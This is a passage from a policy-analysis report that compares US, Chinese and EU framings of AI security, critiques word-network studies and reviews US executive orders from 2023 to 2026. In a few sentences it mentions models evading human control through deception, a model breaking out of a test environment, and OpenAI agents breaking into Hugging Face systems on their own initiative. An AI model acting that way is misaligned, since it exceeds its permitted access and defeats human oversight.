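Existing applications of the theory to AI concern military power and national strategy much more than the safety of frontier models. Şahin (2026), in *Algorithmic Bipolarity*, asks why the United States and China organise military AI differently although both face similar pressure from faster decision-making in war, more data and more intense competition. Şahin's domestic filters are regime type, the organisation of industry, strategic culture together with leaders' perceptions, and data law.

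Şahin compared the official strategies, institutions and military programmes of the United States and China, and found that their aims converge. Both armed forces want to combine data from land, sea, air, space and cyber operations, connect sensors to weapons more quickly, and use more autonomous systems. But American military AI comes from a network of companies, universities and agencies. A company can object to a project or leave it, as Google left Project Maven, a programme for analysing drone footage. In China, a centralised party-state plans the work and integrates civilian technology into the armed forces.

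This result fits neoclassical realism, but the comparison is a weak test of it. Because Şahin treats the outside pressure as the same for both countries, the study cannot show what difference more or less pressure would make. All four filters also differ between the two countries, so it cannot show which one matters. Some of the evidence even suggests that the two militaries are becoming organised more alike. The Pentagon combined its data and AI work under a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and in 2024 China created an Information Support Force directly under its highest military body. Şahin interprets the American change as an effort to reduce fragmentation and the Chinese one as an effort to centralise data, but both gave the centre more control.

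*A comparative analysis of the United States and China's experience* (Danilov, Danilova and Dubrovskiy, 2026), a study from RUDN University in Moscow, cites Rose as its framework. But it compares military doctrine, organisation and future weapons without tracing how domestic politics filters outside pressure. It concludes that the two countries are level in the number of advanced weapons systems under development. China's army and companies cooperate closely, while some American technology companies are reluctant to work with the Pentagon. That reluctance is a good example of how state–society relations can filter outside pressure.

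Danilov and colleagues describe a less orderly Chinese army than Şahin does. In their account, central programmes run alongside those of individual services and military districts, which encourages experiment but risks waste. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban fully autonomous weapons, so Danilov and colleagues overstate when they claim that American doctrine rules them out. They acknowledge that open sources reveal little about military AI.

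The third application deals with national strategy. In *China's AI Development Goals in International Relations (2006-2024)*, Simbar and Fasihi Moghadam Lakani (2025), of the University of Guilan in Iran, analysed Chinese plans and leaders' statements, from a science programme begun in 2006 to the AI Plus initiative of 2024. They treat senior leaders' perceptions as the link between international pressure and policy. They find that China wants AI to promote economic growth, narrow its military gap with the major powers, extend its influence and eventually bring about a peaceful shift in the balance of power.

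The study covers many more documents than earlier work, most of which relied on one or two plans from 2015 and 2017. Its reasoning is circular, however, because Simbar and Fasihi Moghadam Lakani infer leaders' perceptions from official texts, then use those perceptions to explain the goals in the same texts. Public plans also reflect what leaders want their readers to believe. Diaries, internal speeches or interviews with officials would be better evidence of what leaders think, but outsiders can rarely obtain such sources in China.

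None of these studies examines why the dangers of a commercial model itself would lead a government to test or restrict it, so they apply mainly to the rivalry framing.

### Rival explanations

Kot's Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), explains the race with a version of defensive realism. A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state less secure. Kot argues that AI worsens the dilemma because the same chips and models have civilian and military uses. When states cannot easily tell those uses apart, which Kot calls low "dual-use distinguishability", a government that wants only security may still compete because it cannot confirm that its rival's intentions are peaceful.

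Other scholars had attributed this ambiguity to the technology. Kot adds two sources in the rival country's political economy: the state's control over private business and the integration of civilian and military industry. Suppose an American company sells chips to a Chinese cloud provider. The seller has some reason to regard the sale as civilian if the provider can refuse requests from the army, but if the state can direct the provider, or the provider already supplies the army, the seller cannot know what the chips will be used for.

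Kot tests the argument on American export controls since the 1990s. For years, Washington approved exports of dual-use goods for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen China's armed forces. As Chinese companies, the state and the army became more closely connected, particularly under Xi Jinping, American officials found it harder to tell the two kinds of export apart. They turned to restrictions on China as a whole, including the chip controls of 7 October 2022.

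Both of Kot's factors are domestic features of China that affect policy in Washington. On Kot's account, American controls should tighten as China's state and companies grow closer and loosen as they separate, whoever is president. A neoclassical realist would also look at domestic politics in Washington, because the controls can change with the president even if nothing changes in China. President Trump's approval of H200 chip sales to China fits the neoclassical realist account better, since there was no sign that Chinese companies had become more independent of the state.

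Kot warns that a single case cannot show that the argument applies elsewhere, and also considers that distinguishability may not be a separate cause. An official who already fears China may find its companies hard to trust for that reason alone. The theory also explains little about hazards, because a model that breaks out of a test environment is dangerous even if everyone knows that its purpose was civilian.

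Scholars who think China's policy has mainly internal causes pose a different challenge. Liu and Tan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Authority*, attribute the policy to a political culture they call "Sage-King governance", in which people look to a wise and virtuous ruler to lead society towards an ideal order, the Great Union (*datong*). Technology is the means of reaching that order, so the public accepts strong state direction of AI. On this view, China pursues AI more to fulfil its own idea of a good society than to dominate the world.

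Neoclassical realists could include this tradition under strategic culture. The disagreement is over whether culture filters outside pressure or drives policy by itself. Liu and Tan's history gives some support to the first view. They divide Chinese science policy since 1949 into three periods, with breaks in 1978 and 2012, but an ancient tradition cannot alone explain why policy changed in those years. They also describe a clear case of outside pressure, writing that the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 made China more anxious to develop defence technology.

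Shkurti Özdemir (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Dynamics'*, compares three explanations of military competition from Barry Buzan, a founder of securitization theory. States may be reacting to their rivals' weapons, domestic interests may be pushing for new ones, or the general advance of technology may be forcing every state to modernise. She finds some truth in all three but considers the last, the "technological imperative", the main driver. This implies that the United States and China would keep investing in military AI even if their relations improved. But a pressure shared by all advanced states cannot explain why the United States, China and the European Union choose different policies.

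### Objections to the theory

The best-known criticism of neoclassical realism is that its supporters add domestic factors after the fact. In *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* (1999), Jeffrey Legro and Andrew Moravcsik argued that realism had once made a distinctive claim, that material power explains what states do even when their ideas and institutions differ. They said newer realists kept the name but used ideas and institutions to explain the cases that power could not, borrowing from the theories they claimed to improve on. If a scholar can add a new domestic factor whenever a prediction fails, no evidence can count against the theory.

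Ripsman and colleagues have a partial answer. They limit the domestic factors to four groups and specify when each should matter, so a scholar can't simply choose whichever factor fits. But the groups are broad enough to include almost anything that happens inside a country. In the table, leaders' images suggest that American policy will swing, while strategic culture suggests that it will stay the same, so a careless reader could claim success either way. Distinguishing short periods from long ones makes this harder, because particular orders and appointments should change with the president, while the aim of technological leadership should survive several presidencies. If that aim changed every four years, the prediction about strategic culture would be wrong, even if a prediction in another row was right.

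Kevin Narizny raised a deeper objection in *On Systemic Paradigms and Domestic Politics* (2017). He argued that a theory that includes domestic politics should begin with what domestic groups want, because governments get their goals from those groups. On this view, a chipmaker that lobbies for sales to China is trying to make its own interest national policy, not filtering a national interest that already exists. A neoclassical realist could reply that the chipmaker's interest depends on the United States' international position, since the company has something valuable to sell only because American technology is ahead. That is a fair point, but it shows only that international and domestic causes affect each other, not that international causes come first.

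The European Union poses a separate problem for the theory because it is not a state. It has no army or intelligence service comparable to those of the United States or China, and under its founding treaty national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Neoclassical realists can reply that the EU acts much like a state in the fields where its members have given it authority, including trade and the single market, and that the division of powers between the EU and its members counts as a domestic institution under the theory.

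This reply makes the prediction about EU institutions almost true by definition. They use market law because it is their main power, so the choice reveals little about how European leaders see AI. A better test would apply the theory to member states that have both intelligence services and AI companies. If the French government handles frontier AI through its security agencies while supporting market rules at the EU level, then the EU's regulatory framing reflects its limited powers more than a European belief that AI is an ordinary product.

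## Measuring the framing in policy documents

To test predictions about how governments frame AI, researchers need evidence of what officials think the problem is, and the most plentiful source is what governments publish. Some researchers use software to count which words appear near each other in these texts. Others read fewer texts closely and label each passage by hand. The two methods have produced different results for the United States, China and the European Union.

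### Guo and Zhang's word networks

Guo and Zhang made the most detailed count in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026). They asked why governments that all talk about "safety" and "risk" write such different rules, and collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They argue that securitization theory explains how AI reached the top of the agenda but explains little about what officials do next. They explain that with "institutional logics", the settled habits by which an organisation turns a vague danger into routine work. They expected the EU to treat AI as a product to certify, the United States to manage its risks sector by sector, and China to treat it as a matter of social order.

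Guo and Zhang's software first split the texts into tokens, the units it counts, and joined phrases such as "conformity assessment" into single tokens. It then moved a 15-token window through the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. The researchers calculated three main measures from these records.

Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) shows whether two terms share windows more often than chance would produce:

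NPMI(x,y) = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] / (−ln p(x,y))

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both terms. If the terms occurred independently, p(x,y) would equal p(x)p(y), so the fraction in square brackets would be 1 and its logarithm 0. Dividing by −ln p(x,y) keeps the score between −1, for terms that never appear in the same window, and 1, for terms that appear only together.

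The other two measures describe a network in which each term is a point and links join associated terms. A term's degree centrality is the share of the other terms it is linked to. Its eigenvector centrality is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, weighted by the strength of the links, so a term scores high if it has strong links to other high-scoring terms. Guo and Zhang take high degree centrality as a sign of what a government sees as the main thing to govern, and high eigenvector centrality as a sign of the "execution core", the machinery through which officials act.

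| Result | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | "High-risk" (0.367) | "Risk" (0.388) | *Anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | "Conformity assessment" (0.455) | "Education" (0.437) | "Generation/synthesis" (0.484) |
| Closest neighbour of "safety" by NPMI | "Health" (0.517) | "Robustness" (0.383) | "Stability" (0.242) |
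| What the government governs, in Guo and Zhang's reading | A high-risk product | A reliable system | Social and technical infrastructure |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three powers use the word "safety" to govern different things. EU officials who ask whether an AI system is safe want to know whether a product meets standards for health and rights. American officials want to know how likely a system is to fail in a particular use, and Chinese officials want to know how a service affects social stability. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that there is no rule for converting one government's answer into another's. This problem would remain even if officials sincerely wanted to cooperate.

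### The Chinese score worked by hand

*Anquan* appears in 2,294 windows of the Chinese texts, "stability" (*wending*) in 135, and both in 128. Guo and Zhang do not give the total number of windows, but a total of about 6,200 reproduces their score. The calculations from here on are this report's own and use only the counts and scores in Guo and Zhang's tables.

If there are 6,200 windows, the share containing *anquan* is 0.370 and the share containing "stability" is 0.0218. By chance, the two would appear together in 0.370 × 0.0218, or 0.0081, of the windows, which is about 50. They appear together in 128 windows, a share of 0.0206 and 2.56 times the chance figure. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2.56 (0.94) by −ln 0.0206 (3.88) gives 0.242, the published score. The same total also reproduces the score for *anquan* and "rights/interests", 0.225, so the estimate is probably close.

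The same method gives totals for the other two sets of texts.

| Windows containing | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety" or *anquan* | 1,626 | 280 | 2,294 |
| The closest neighbour | 975 | 15 | 135 |
| Both | 715 | 14 | 128 |
| Any terms (inferred total) | about 7,400 | about 2,000 | about 6,200 |

These totals are surprisingly small, since the AI Act alone runs to tens of thousands of words. The 49 American terms in Guo and Zhang's appendix occur 1,934 times in total, almost as many as the number of American windows. The software therefore seems to have discarded most other words before moving the window. If so, a 15-token window covers much more of the original text than the single complex clause Guo and Zhang intended, and two "neighbours" may come from different sentences.

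The scores are also hard to compare across countries. Because *anquan* appears in more than a third of the Chinese windows, other words often appear alongside it by chance. Even if all 135 windows with "stability" had contained *anquan*, the score would have been only 0.26. The Chinese score of 0.242 is close to that maximum, so it does not mean that the link between *anquan* and "stability" is weaker than the one between "safety" and "health" in Europe.

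### How few words some results depend on

Because the 15-token window moves one token at a time, a word that occurs once normally appears in 15 windows. In Guo and Zhang's tables, for example, "employment" occurs 16 times in the American texts and appears in 240 windows, 15 times as many. Common words average fewer than 15 windows per occurrence because one window can contain the same word more than once.

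"Robustness" and "reliability", the second-closest neighbour of "safety", each appear in 15 American windows, so each almost certainly occurs only once in the whole American corpus. The claim that American officials understand safety as an engineering property therefore relies heavily on two single occurrences, possibly in the same passage. The EU texts use "robustness" 31 times, and about 9% of their "safety" windows contain it, compared with 5% of the American ones. By this measure, the engineering view of safety is more common in the EU texts than in the American ones.

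The American pairing of "safety" with "harm" is better supported. "Harm" occurs 72 times and appears in more than half of the "safety" windows, though its NPMI score is only 0.182. NPMI tends to favour rare words that happen to appear near the word of interest, so analysts often set a minimum number of occurrences. A minimum of five would have removed both "robustness" and "reliability" from the American list.

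The European result is much more reliable, because "health" occurs 83 times and nearly three-quarters of the windows around it also contain "safety". But much of this overlap may come from a stock phrase, since the AI Act repeatedly lists "health, safety and fundamental rights" as the things it protects.

The Chinese result falls between the two. "Stability" (*wending*) appears in 135 windows, which implies about nine occurrences, nearly all of them near *anquan*. "Society" occurs 43 times and also appears near *anquan* more often than expected by chance, which supports Guo and Zhang's reading. However, *wending* can describe a stable service as well as a stable society. China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI, for example, require providers to offer a safe, stable and continuous service. Someone would have to read the nine sentences to see how many use the word this way. If several do,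 Chinese officials are asking for reliability, which is what Guo and Zhang say the Americans want.

### Problems with the networks

Guo and Zhang describe *anquan* as a "super-node" that bridges technical terms and political aims, but their figures give little support for this. Every published degree score is a multiple of 1/49, which suggests that each network has 50 terms. *Anquan* is joined to 14 of the other 49 terms, the same number as "safety" in both the European and American networks. The usual measure of bridging is betweenness, the share of shortest routes between other terms that pass through a given term. *Anquan* scores 0.051, about the same as "safety" in the American network and well below the Chinese terms for "research and development" (0.298) and "algorithm" (0.286).

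*Anquan* appears in a larger share of windows (37%) than "safety" does in the EU texts (22%) or the American ones (14%), partly because *anquan* also means "security". Counting windows that contain either "safety" or "security" raises the EU share to 27% and the American share to 25%, which closes about a third of the gap for the EU texts and about half for the American ones.

The "execution core" has a different problem. Terms that always appear together in a list raise one another's eigenvector scores, so one repeated list can be mistaken for the machinery of government. "Finance" occurs only six times in the American texts but has one of the highest scores, along with education, employment, justice and health. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* has a very similar list, in a request for extra protection of data in "sensitive domains, including health, work, education,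 criminal justice, and finance". It also constantly uses the term "automated systems", the most frequent in the American corpus. The Blueprint may therefore be among the texts, although it was published in October 2022, before Guo and Zhang's period begins. It was a non-binding statement about civil rights, and a poor guide to how the government would handle a model that can attack computer networks.

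The Chinese core may also come mainly from one source, China's 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content, which require companies to add identifiers to such content. The core's four highest-scoring terms in the appendix are "generation/synthesis", "identifier", "add" and "content", which together closely match the subject of those rules.

The European figures also show signs of faulty processing. The appendix records "high-risk" 440 times, but the list of words near "safety" includes it twice, each time in only 15 windows. "Notified body", the EU's term for an approved inspection company, occurs 66 times in the appendix but also in only 15 windows. The software probably treated some phrases as single terms in one calculation but not in the other. Guo and Zhang note that "conformity assessment" is missing from the words closest to "safety" and infer that EU law keeps its goal separate from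 its procedures, but the same fault could explain the term's absence.

None of these problems shows that the three governments think alike. The EU texts clearly mention certification often, and the Chinese ones do link *anquan* to society. But the study gives little information about frontier AI, because its texts cover AI in general, from hiring software to facial recognition, and all predate the events of 2026. The European list does include "general-purpose AI" and "systemic risk", which concern the most capable models. No American term in the appendix refers to a rival, an adversary or an export, so the networks cannot show whether rivalry with China motivated US policy, even though the United States tightened its chip controls during the same period.

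### Whether different words mean different objects

Even if the counts were perfect, some of the differences that Guo and Zhang attribute to government might come from the type of document. The AI Act is a statute that binds companies, Executive Order 14110 was a president's instruction to his agencies, and the Global AI Governance Initiative is a diplomatic statement. A law that creates a certification system has to mention certificates, whatever its drafters believe about AI. Comparing documents of one type, such as each power's instructions to its civil servants on using AI, would separate the effect of government from the effect of document type.

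Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2026), in *Moving beyond competition*, found similar differences in vocabulary but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They examined 714 documents issued between 2016 and March 2024 by the United Nations, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Using ChatGPT to help identify themes, they found that each organisation first approached AI through its own mandate: development for the UN, security for NATO, trade for the WTO and policy coordination for the OECD. They describe these approaches as complementary and see them as a basis for cooperation in fields such as health care and farming. International organisations have less reason to compete than great powers do, so this optimism may not apply to the United States and China. Still, the contrasting conclusions show that researchers can interpret differences in vocabulary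 as either a division of labour or a failure to communicate.

Guo and Zhang also argue that their findings undermine realism, because governments that govern different things cannot be competing for the same asset. This does not follow. American and Chinese companies want the same advanced chips, even if their governments define "safety" differently in texts about consumer services. A military planner in Beijing can worry about an American lead without sharing Washington's definition of AI risk.

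### American speech acts read closely

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) focuses mainly on the security language missing from Guo and Zhang's American network. It analyses 25 "speech acts", statements meant to have an effect as well as to describe something. They came from US government bodies, technical and scientific organisations and experts, and the press (chiefly CNN and *The New York Times*). The study included only statements made through established channels by speakers with authority or recognised expertise.

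For the government group, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells searched official websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They included texts that contradicted one another, but the search favoured documents about danger. The results can therefore show how speakers who discuss danger differ, but not how much of American AI policy uses security language.

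They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "militarization" and "regulation", and counted how often each appeared. "Security" appeared most often, 1,367 times, followed by "risk" with 1,135, while "threat" had 383. They then looked for threat-based speech, which names an enemy and stresses urgency, and risk-based speech, which calls for continuing precaution, as in riskification.

The codes that appeared together fit this division fairly well. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times. "Risk" was about three times as common as "threat" overall, but that explains only part of the gap. "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. Two speech acts, including a 2024 speech on sustainable development by Secretary of State Antony Blinken, fitted neither pattern and treated AI as ordinary politics.

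The clearest contrast is between Biden's 2023 executive order and a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. "Regulation" made up 20.32% of all codes in the order and 3.34% in the report, while "militarization" made up 1.60% in the order and 10.67% in the report. The report mentioned China 696 times.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the speaker's institution explains much of this difference, because defence bodies have a mandate to look for enemies and civilian agencies already have tools for managing risk. Perceived competition with other powers also encourages threat-based language. They suggest the president's politics may also matter, since most threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most risk-based ones from Biden's. They call that evidence inconclusive, and Trump's 2020 order on the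 government's own use of AI mostly used the milder language.

The comparison cannot separate these drivers because the commission's report and Biden's order differ in author, purpose, date and president, and ChatGPT was released between them. A better comparison would keep the president the same by setting Biden's order against the national security memorandum on AI that his White House issued a year later, in October 2024. If the memorandum used more threat-based language than the order, the president's politics could not be the reason.

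Scientists and technical organisations mostly spoke about humanity as a whole. Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver call this "macrosecuritization", in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state. For example, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. There were exceptions, such as a 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner presented the "free world" as needing protection and China as a leading threat to it. The scientists' language is close to the hazard framing, while Aschenbrenner's essay and the commission's report are closer to the rivalry framing.

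Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells claim that the language officials choose affects policy. Treating AI as a national threat can encourage militarization and a less cautious race, and in an extreme case might tempt one state to attack another's data centres. But it can also help other countries. For example, a government that makes companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies also keeps the weights from terrorists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore think that how officials define the threat and which measures they choose matter more than whether the thing to be protected is the nation or humanity.

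They also point out that many proposals need no securitization. Biden's order, for example, required developers of large models to report on training and test results, and drug and aircraft makers already accept similar duties. Securitization would probably be necessary for the government to register, monitor and control every model above a certain capability. They prefer risk-based language that eventually leads to ordinary politics, though they warn that constant talk of risk can make insecurity seem normal.

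The case for these consequences rests on theory and historical comparison. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells did not compare what happened after threat-based and risk-based speeches, and they do not report whether a second reader would have assigned the same codes. Their study is good evidence that American institutions speak about AI in different ways, but much weaker evidence that this language changed policy.

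### Competition over the rules themselves

In *Competing ambitions regarding the global governance of artificial intelligence*, Mokry and Gurol (2024) compared the ambitions of China, the United States and the EU using frame analysis, which examines how a text defines a problem and its solution. They found that all three felt a need to position themselves in a race to lead on AI regulation. The result was a flurry of proposals, with concrete ideas for coordinating rules a secondary concern. The three had only recently begun to explain why global regulation was necessary and what benefits their own proposals offered.

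Mokry and Gurol conclude that global regulation has become an instrument of power, which could further fragment international institutions and deepen tension among the three. This complicates the division between the rivalry and regulatory framings, because a government may propose a technical standard partly because it wants control over standards. The EU might therefore be acting on rivalry even when it writes product law, although its rival would be another rule-maker rather than a military threat.

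Their explanation for failed coordination differs from Guo and Zhang's. If governments mainly want status, they should quarrel most in visible forums such as summits and cooperate more easily in obscure technical committees. If they are governing different objects, coordination should fail there too, even between friendly powers such as the United States and the EU.

Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) give a third explanation in *How national narratives drive AI policy*. They argue that the three powers tell different historical stories about who they are and what government should do about technology. They recommend that diplomats look for narrow technical fields where practical needs create common ground. Such fields should exist if Mokry and Gurol are right, but would be rare if Guo and Zhang are right.

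Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, emphasise what the powers share. In their close reading, they found that American, Chinese and EU documents all present AI as a tool for solving national problems, a military capability, and a source of manageable risks. They argue that such documents also meet governments' need for reassurance about their own identity and competence, which scholars call ontological security.

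Guo and Zhang's findings and those of Schmid and colleagues can both be true because they describe the texts at different levels of detail. Officials may write about a certified product, a reliable system or a well-supervised service, but in each case they assume that they can keep AI under control. This assumption matters for frontier AI because people who fear losing control of advanced systems reject it.

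### What texts can show about conduct

Counting lets researchers examine more text than anyone could read carefully, and the tables published here let others repeat the calculation or find its faults. It can also reveal patterns that a reader would miss, such as a term that disappears from a country's documents after a change of government. But it cannot easily distinguish whether "stable" describes a society or a server, or whether a speaker is asserting a threat or denying it. Close reading is good at making these distinctions, and can identify the speaker, the threat and the referent object, which are central to securitization theory. However, it covers fewer texts and relies more on the researcher's choice of documents and labels.

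Neither method can show that a writer is sincere. Davutoğlu asks in *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* whether calls for collaboration are honest efforts or rhetoric that hides a growing technological divide. A government would word a call for global cooperation the same way whether it wanted cooperation or wanted to make a rival look selfish.

Official texts are also an incomplete record of what governments do. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy documents describe an ideal and that enforcement may differ. Governments tend to publish strategies and keep their most forceful security measures secret, so a collection of public texts will usually make policy look more like ordinary regulation than it is. For example, a collection of every published American AI strategy would not have included the June 2026 letter that restricted two of Anthropic's models.

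The opposite error can occur when officials use alarming language and then do little. To measure either kind of error, researchers could code the three governments' statements about a single event, such as the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. Before any government acted, they could use the coded statements to predict which body would take charge, what legal power it would use and whom it would restrain, then compare those predictions with what happened. If the predictions were no more accurate than guesses based on each government's past behaviour, the wording would add little to what observers already knew.

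## United States: the official texts from 2023 to 2026

Presidents Biden and Trump both told federal agencies to examine the most capable AI models before release, but with nearly opposite tools. Biden used a national-defence law to make companies report to a civilian department. Trump gave an intelligence agency the power to decide which models the government should examine, and left companies free to refuse. A reader can see this difference by applying the five markers of the framing a government acts on, but not by counting words.

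### Biden's order and memorandum

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covered almost every kind of AI. It told agencies to guard against discrimination by software that screens tenants or decides benefit claims, to protect consumers from fraud, to study the effects of AI on workers and to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content. It assigned most of these tasks to the departments that already handled those subjects, and so treated AI as a matter for ordinary regulation.

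For frontier models, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence, to make companies report to the government on any "dual-use foundation model" they were training or planned to train. The reports had to cover the training, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Biden's definition of such models gave three examples of danger: helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. None of these depends on a foreign rival, so this part of the order used the hazard framing.

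Until the Commerce Department chose better criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which was more than any publicly known model had needed at the time. Companies also had to report computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the first threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, it would take 29 days. Developers could work out from these thresholds whether the duty applied to them. The weakness of the method is that computing power does not measure danger. As training becomes more efficient, a model below the threshold can be as capable as an older one above it.

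The order also addressed rivalry with other countries. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who rented computing power to train large models that could be used in cyberattacks.

The national security memorandum (NSM-25) that Biden issued on 24 October 2024 focused much more on rivalry. He addressed it mainly to the armed forces and intelligence agencies, told them to adopt AI faster, and made foreign operations against American AI companies a high priority for intelligence collection. The memorandum also covered hazards, making the US AI Safety Institute, a small body within the Commerce Department, the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. The NSA would run classified tests of cyber capabilities, and the Department of Energy would run classified tests for nuclear and radiological risks.

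Biden issued both documents, so they allow a comparison under a single president, which the coding study by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells lacked. He gave more space to rivals when he wrote for security agencies, which supports the view that the institution shapes the language more than the president's politics does. However, this is only one pair of texts, and the two differ in purpose.

### Revocation and the race with China

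Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended compulsory federal reporting before the Commerce Department had finished a proposed rule requiring the companies to report every quarter. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

Trump did not replace Biden's security memorandum until 5 June 2026, more than 16 months after he had revoked the civilian order. Neoclassical realists would expect this, since they think aims connected with national power outlast individual presidents. A more practical explanation is that the armed forces needed some rules on AI and the White House took time to write new ones.

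The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the new memorandum says the old one imposed "ideological mandates" and made the armed forces depend on single suppliers. The new memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or other entity can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces rely on. The danger here is an American supplier, which fits neither the rivalry nor the hazard framing. The memorandum also requires the systems that security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", so the administration did care whether people could control AI, at least in the systems the government bought.

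In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But CAISI kept its testing role and concentrated on cyber, biological and chemical risks, which the department called demonstrable. It also gained tasks that fit the framing of AI as a rivalry between countries, including evaluating foreign models. In September 2025 it reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models were less capable and less secure than American ones.

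The AI Action Plan of July 2025 uses both security framings. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports the plan's central claim that winning the AI race is a national security and economic imperative. Trump's advisers recommended fewer regulations, faster data centre construction and tighter enforcement of chip export controls. They also told NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk.

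Although the same plan is titled "Winning the Race", it also assigns CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with weapons. It calls for research into how models work, on the ground that officials cannot safely use poorly understood systems where lives are at stake. These passages had little force because the plan only makes recommendations to agencies and places no duties on companies.

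In December 2025 Trump used national security as an argument against state regulation of AI. The White House's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens with the claim that leadership in AI will promote "national and economic security and dominance across many domains". It presents a patchwork of state laws as the threat, and its main example is a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms. The order created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. Only a court or Congress can cancel a state law, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal statute that would override many state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

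### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), after cancelling an earlier signing in May. Its five sections cover cyber defence and a voluntary review of new models.

In Section 1, which gives the purpose, Trump attributes American leadership in AI to his refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but concedes that advanced AI also introduces "new national security considerations". The stated policy is to strengthen government and private computer systems against outside threats, protect American know-how from theft by adversaries, and develop the country's own AI capabilities.

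Section 2 deals with defence. Within 30 days, the responsible agencies had to prioritise protecting military, intelligence and civilian government networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, had to issue binding directives to other federal agencies and help bodies such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain AI tools for defence. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would work together to find, confirm and fix software flaws. These duties bind the government, and companies' participation in the clearinghouse is voluntary.

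Section 3 contains the review of frontier models, and its clauses work in sequence:

- Under clause (a), agencies develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting White House advisers and CISA.
- Under clause (b), agencies design a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". And it can work with the government to choose those partners.
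- Clause (c) rules out reading the section as authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Under clause (b), the 30 days end when the first trusted partners receive the model, although news reports often describe them as ending at release. If a developer gives a model to selected banks and power companies a month before selling it to the public, the government could see it up to two months before the public does. Thirty days is a maximum, so a much shorter review would still comply.

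An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. In Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the change because companies could fit the review into their other preparations without delaying a release. He added that officials meant the framework only for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for minor updates, though this limit does not appear in the order.

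Clause (c) limits only what officials can do under Section 3, and Section 5 preserves all the powers agencies already had under other laws. The Commerce Department therefore did not contradict the order's wording when it used export-control law to restrict two of Anthropic's models ten days later, though the restriction was hard to reconcile with the order's voluntary approach.

Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. It relies on existing laws against computer intrusion, identity fraud and wire fraud. The order does not address models that break into systems on their own initiative, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face the following month. Under Section 5, nobody can go to court to enforce the order, and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, pays for its publication.

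The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the order as continuing a shift from AI safety to AI security. The hazards covered support this reading. Biden's order named weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, whereas the new order's test for a covered frontier model considers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone design a biological virus but had ordinary hacking skills would not qualify. The order also changes the lead agencies to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. NIST, which had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release, is now one of several bodies they must consult.

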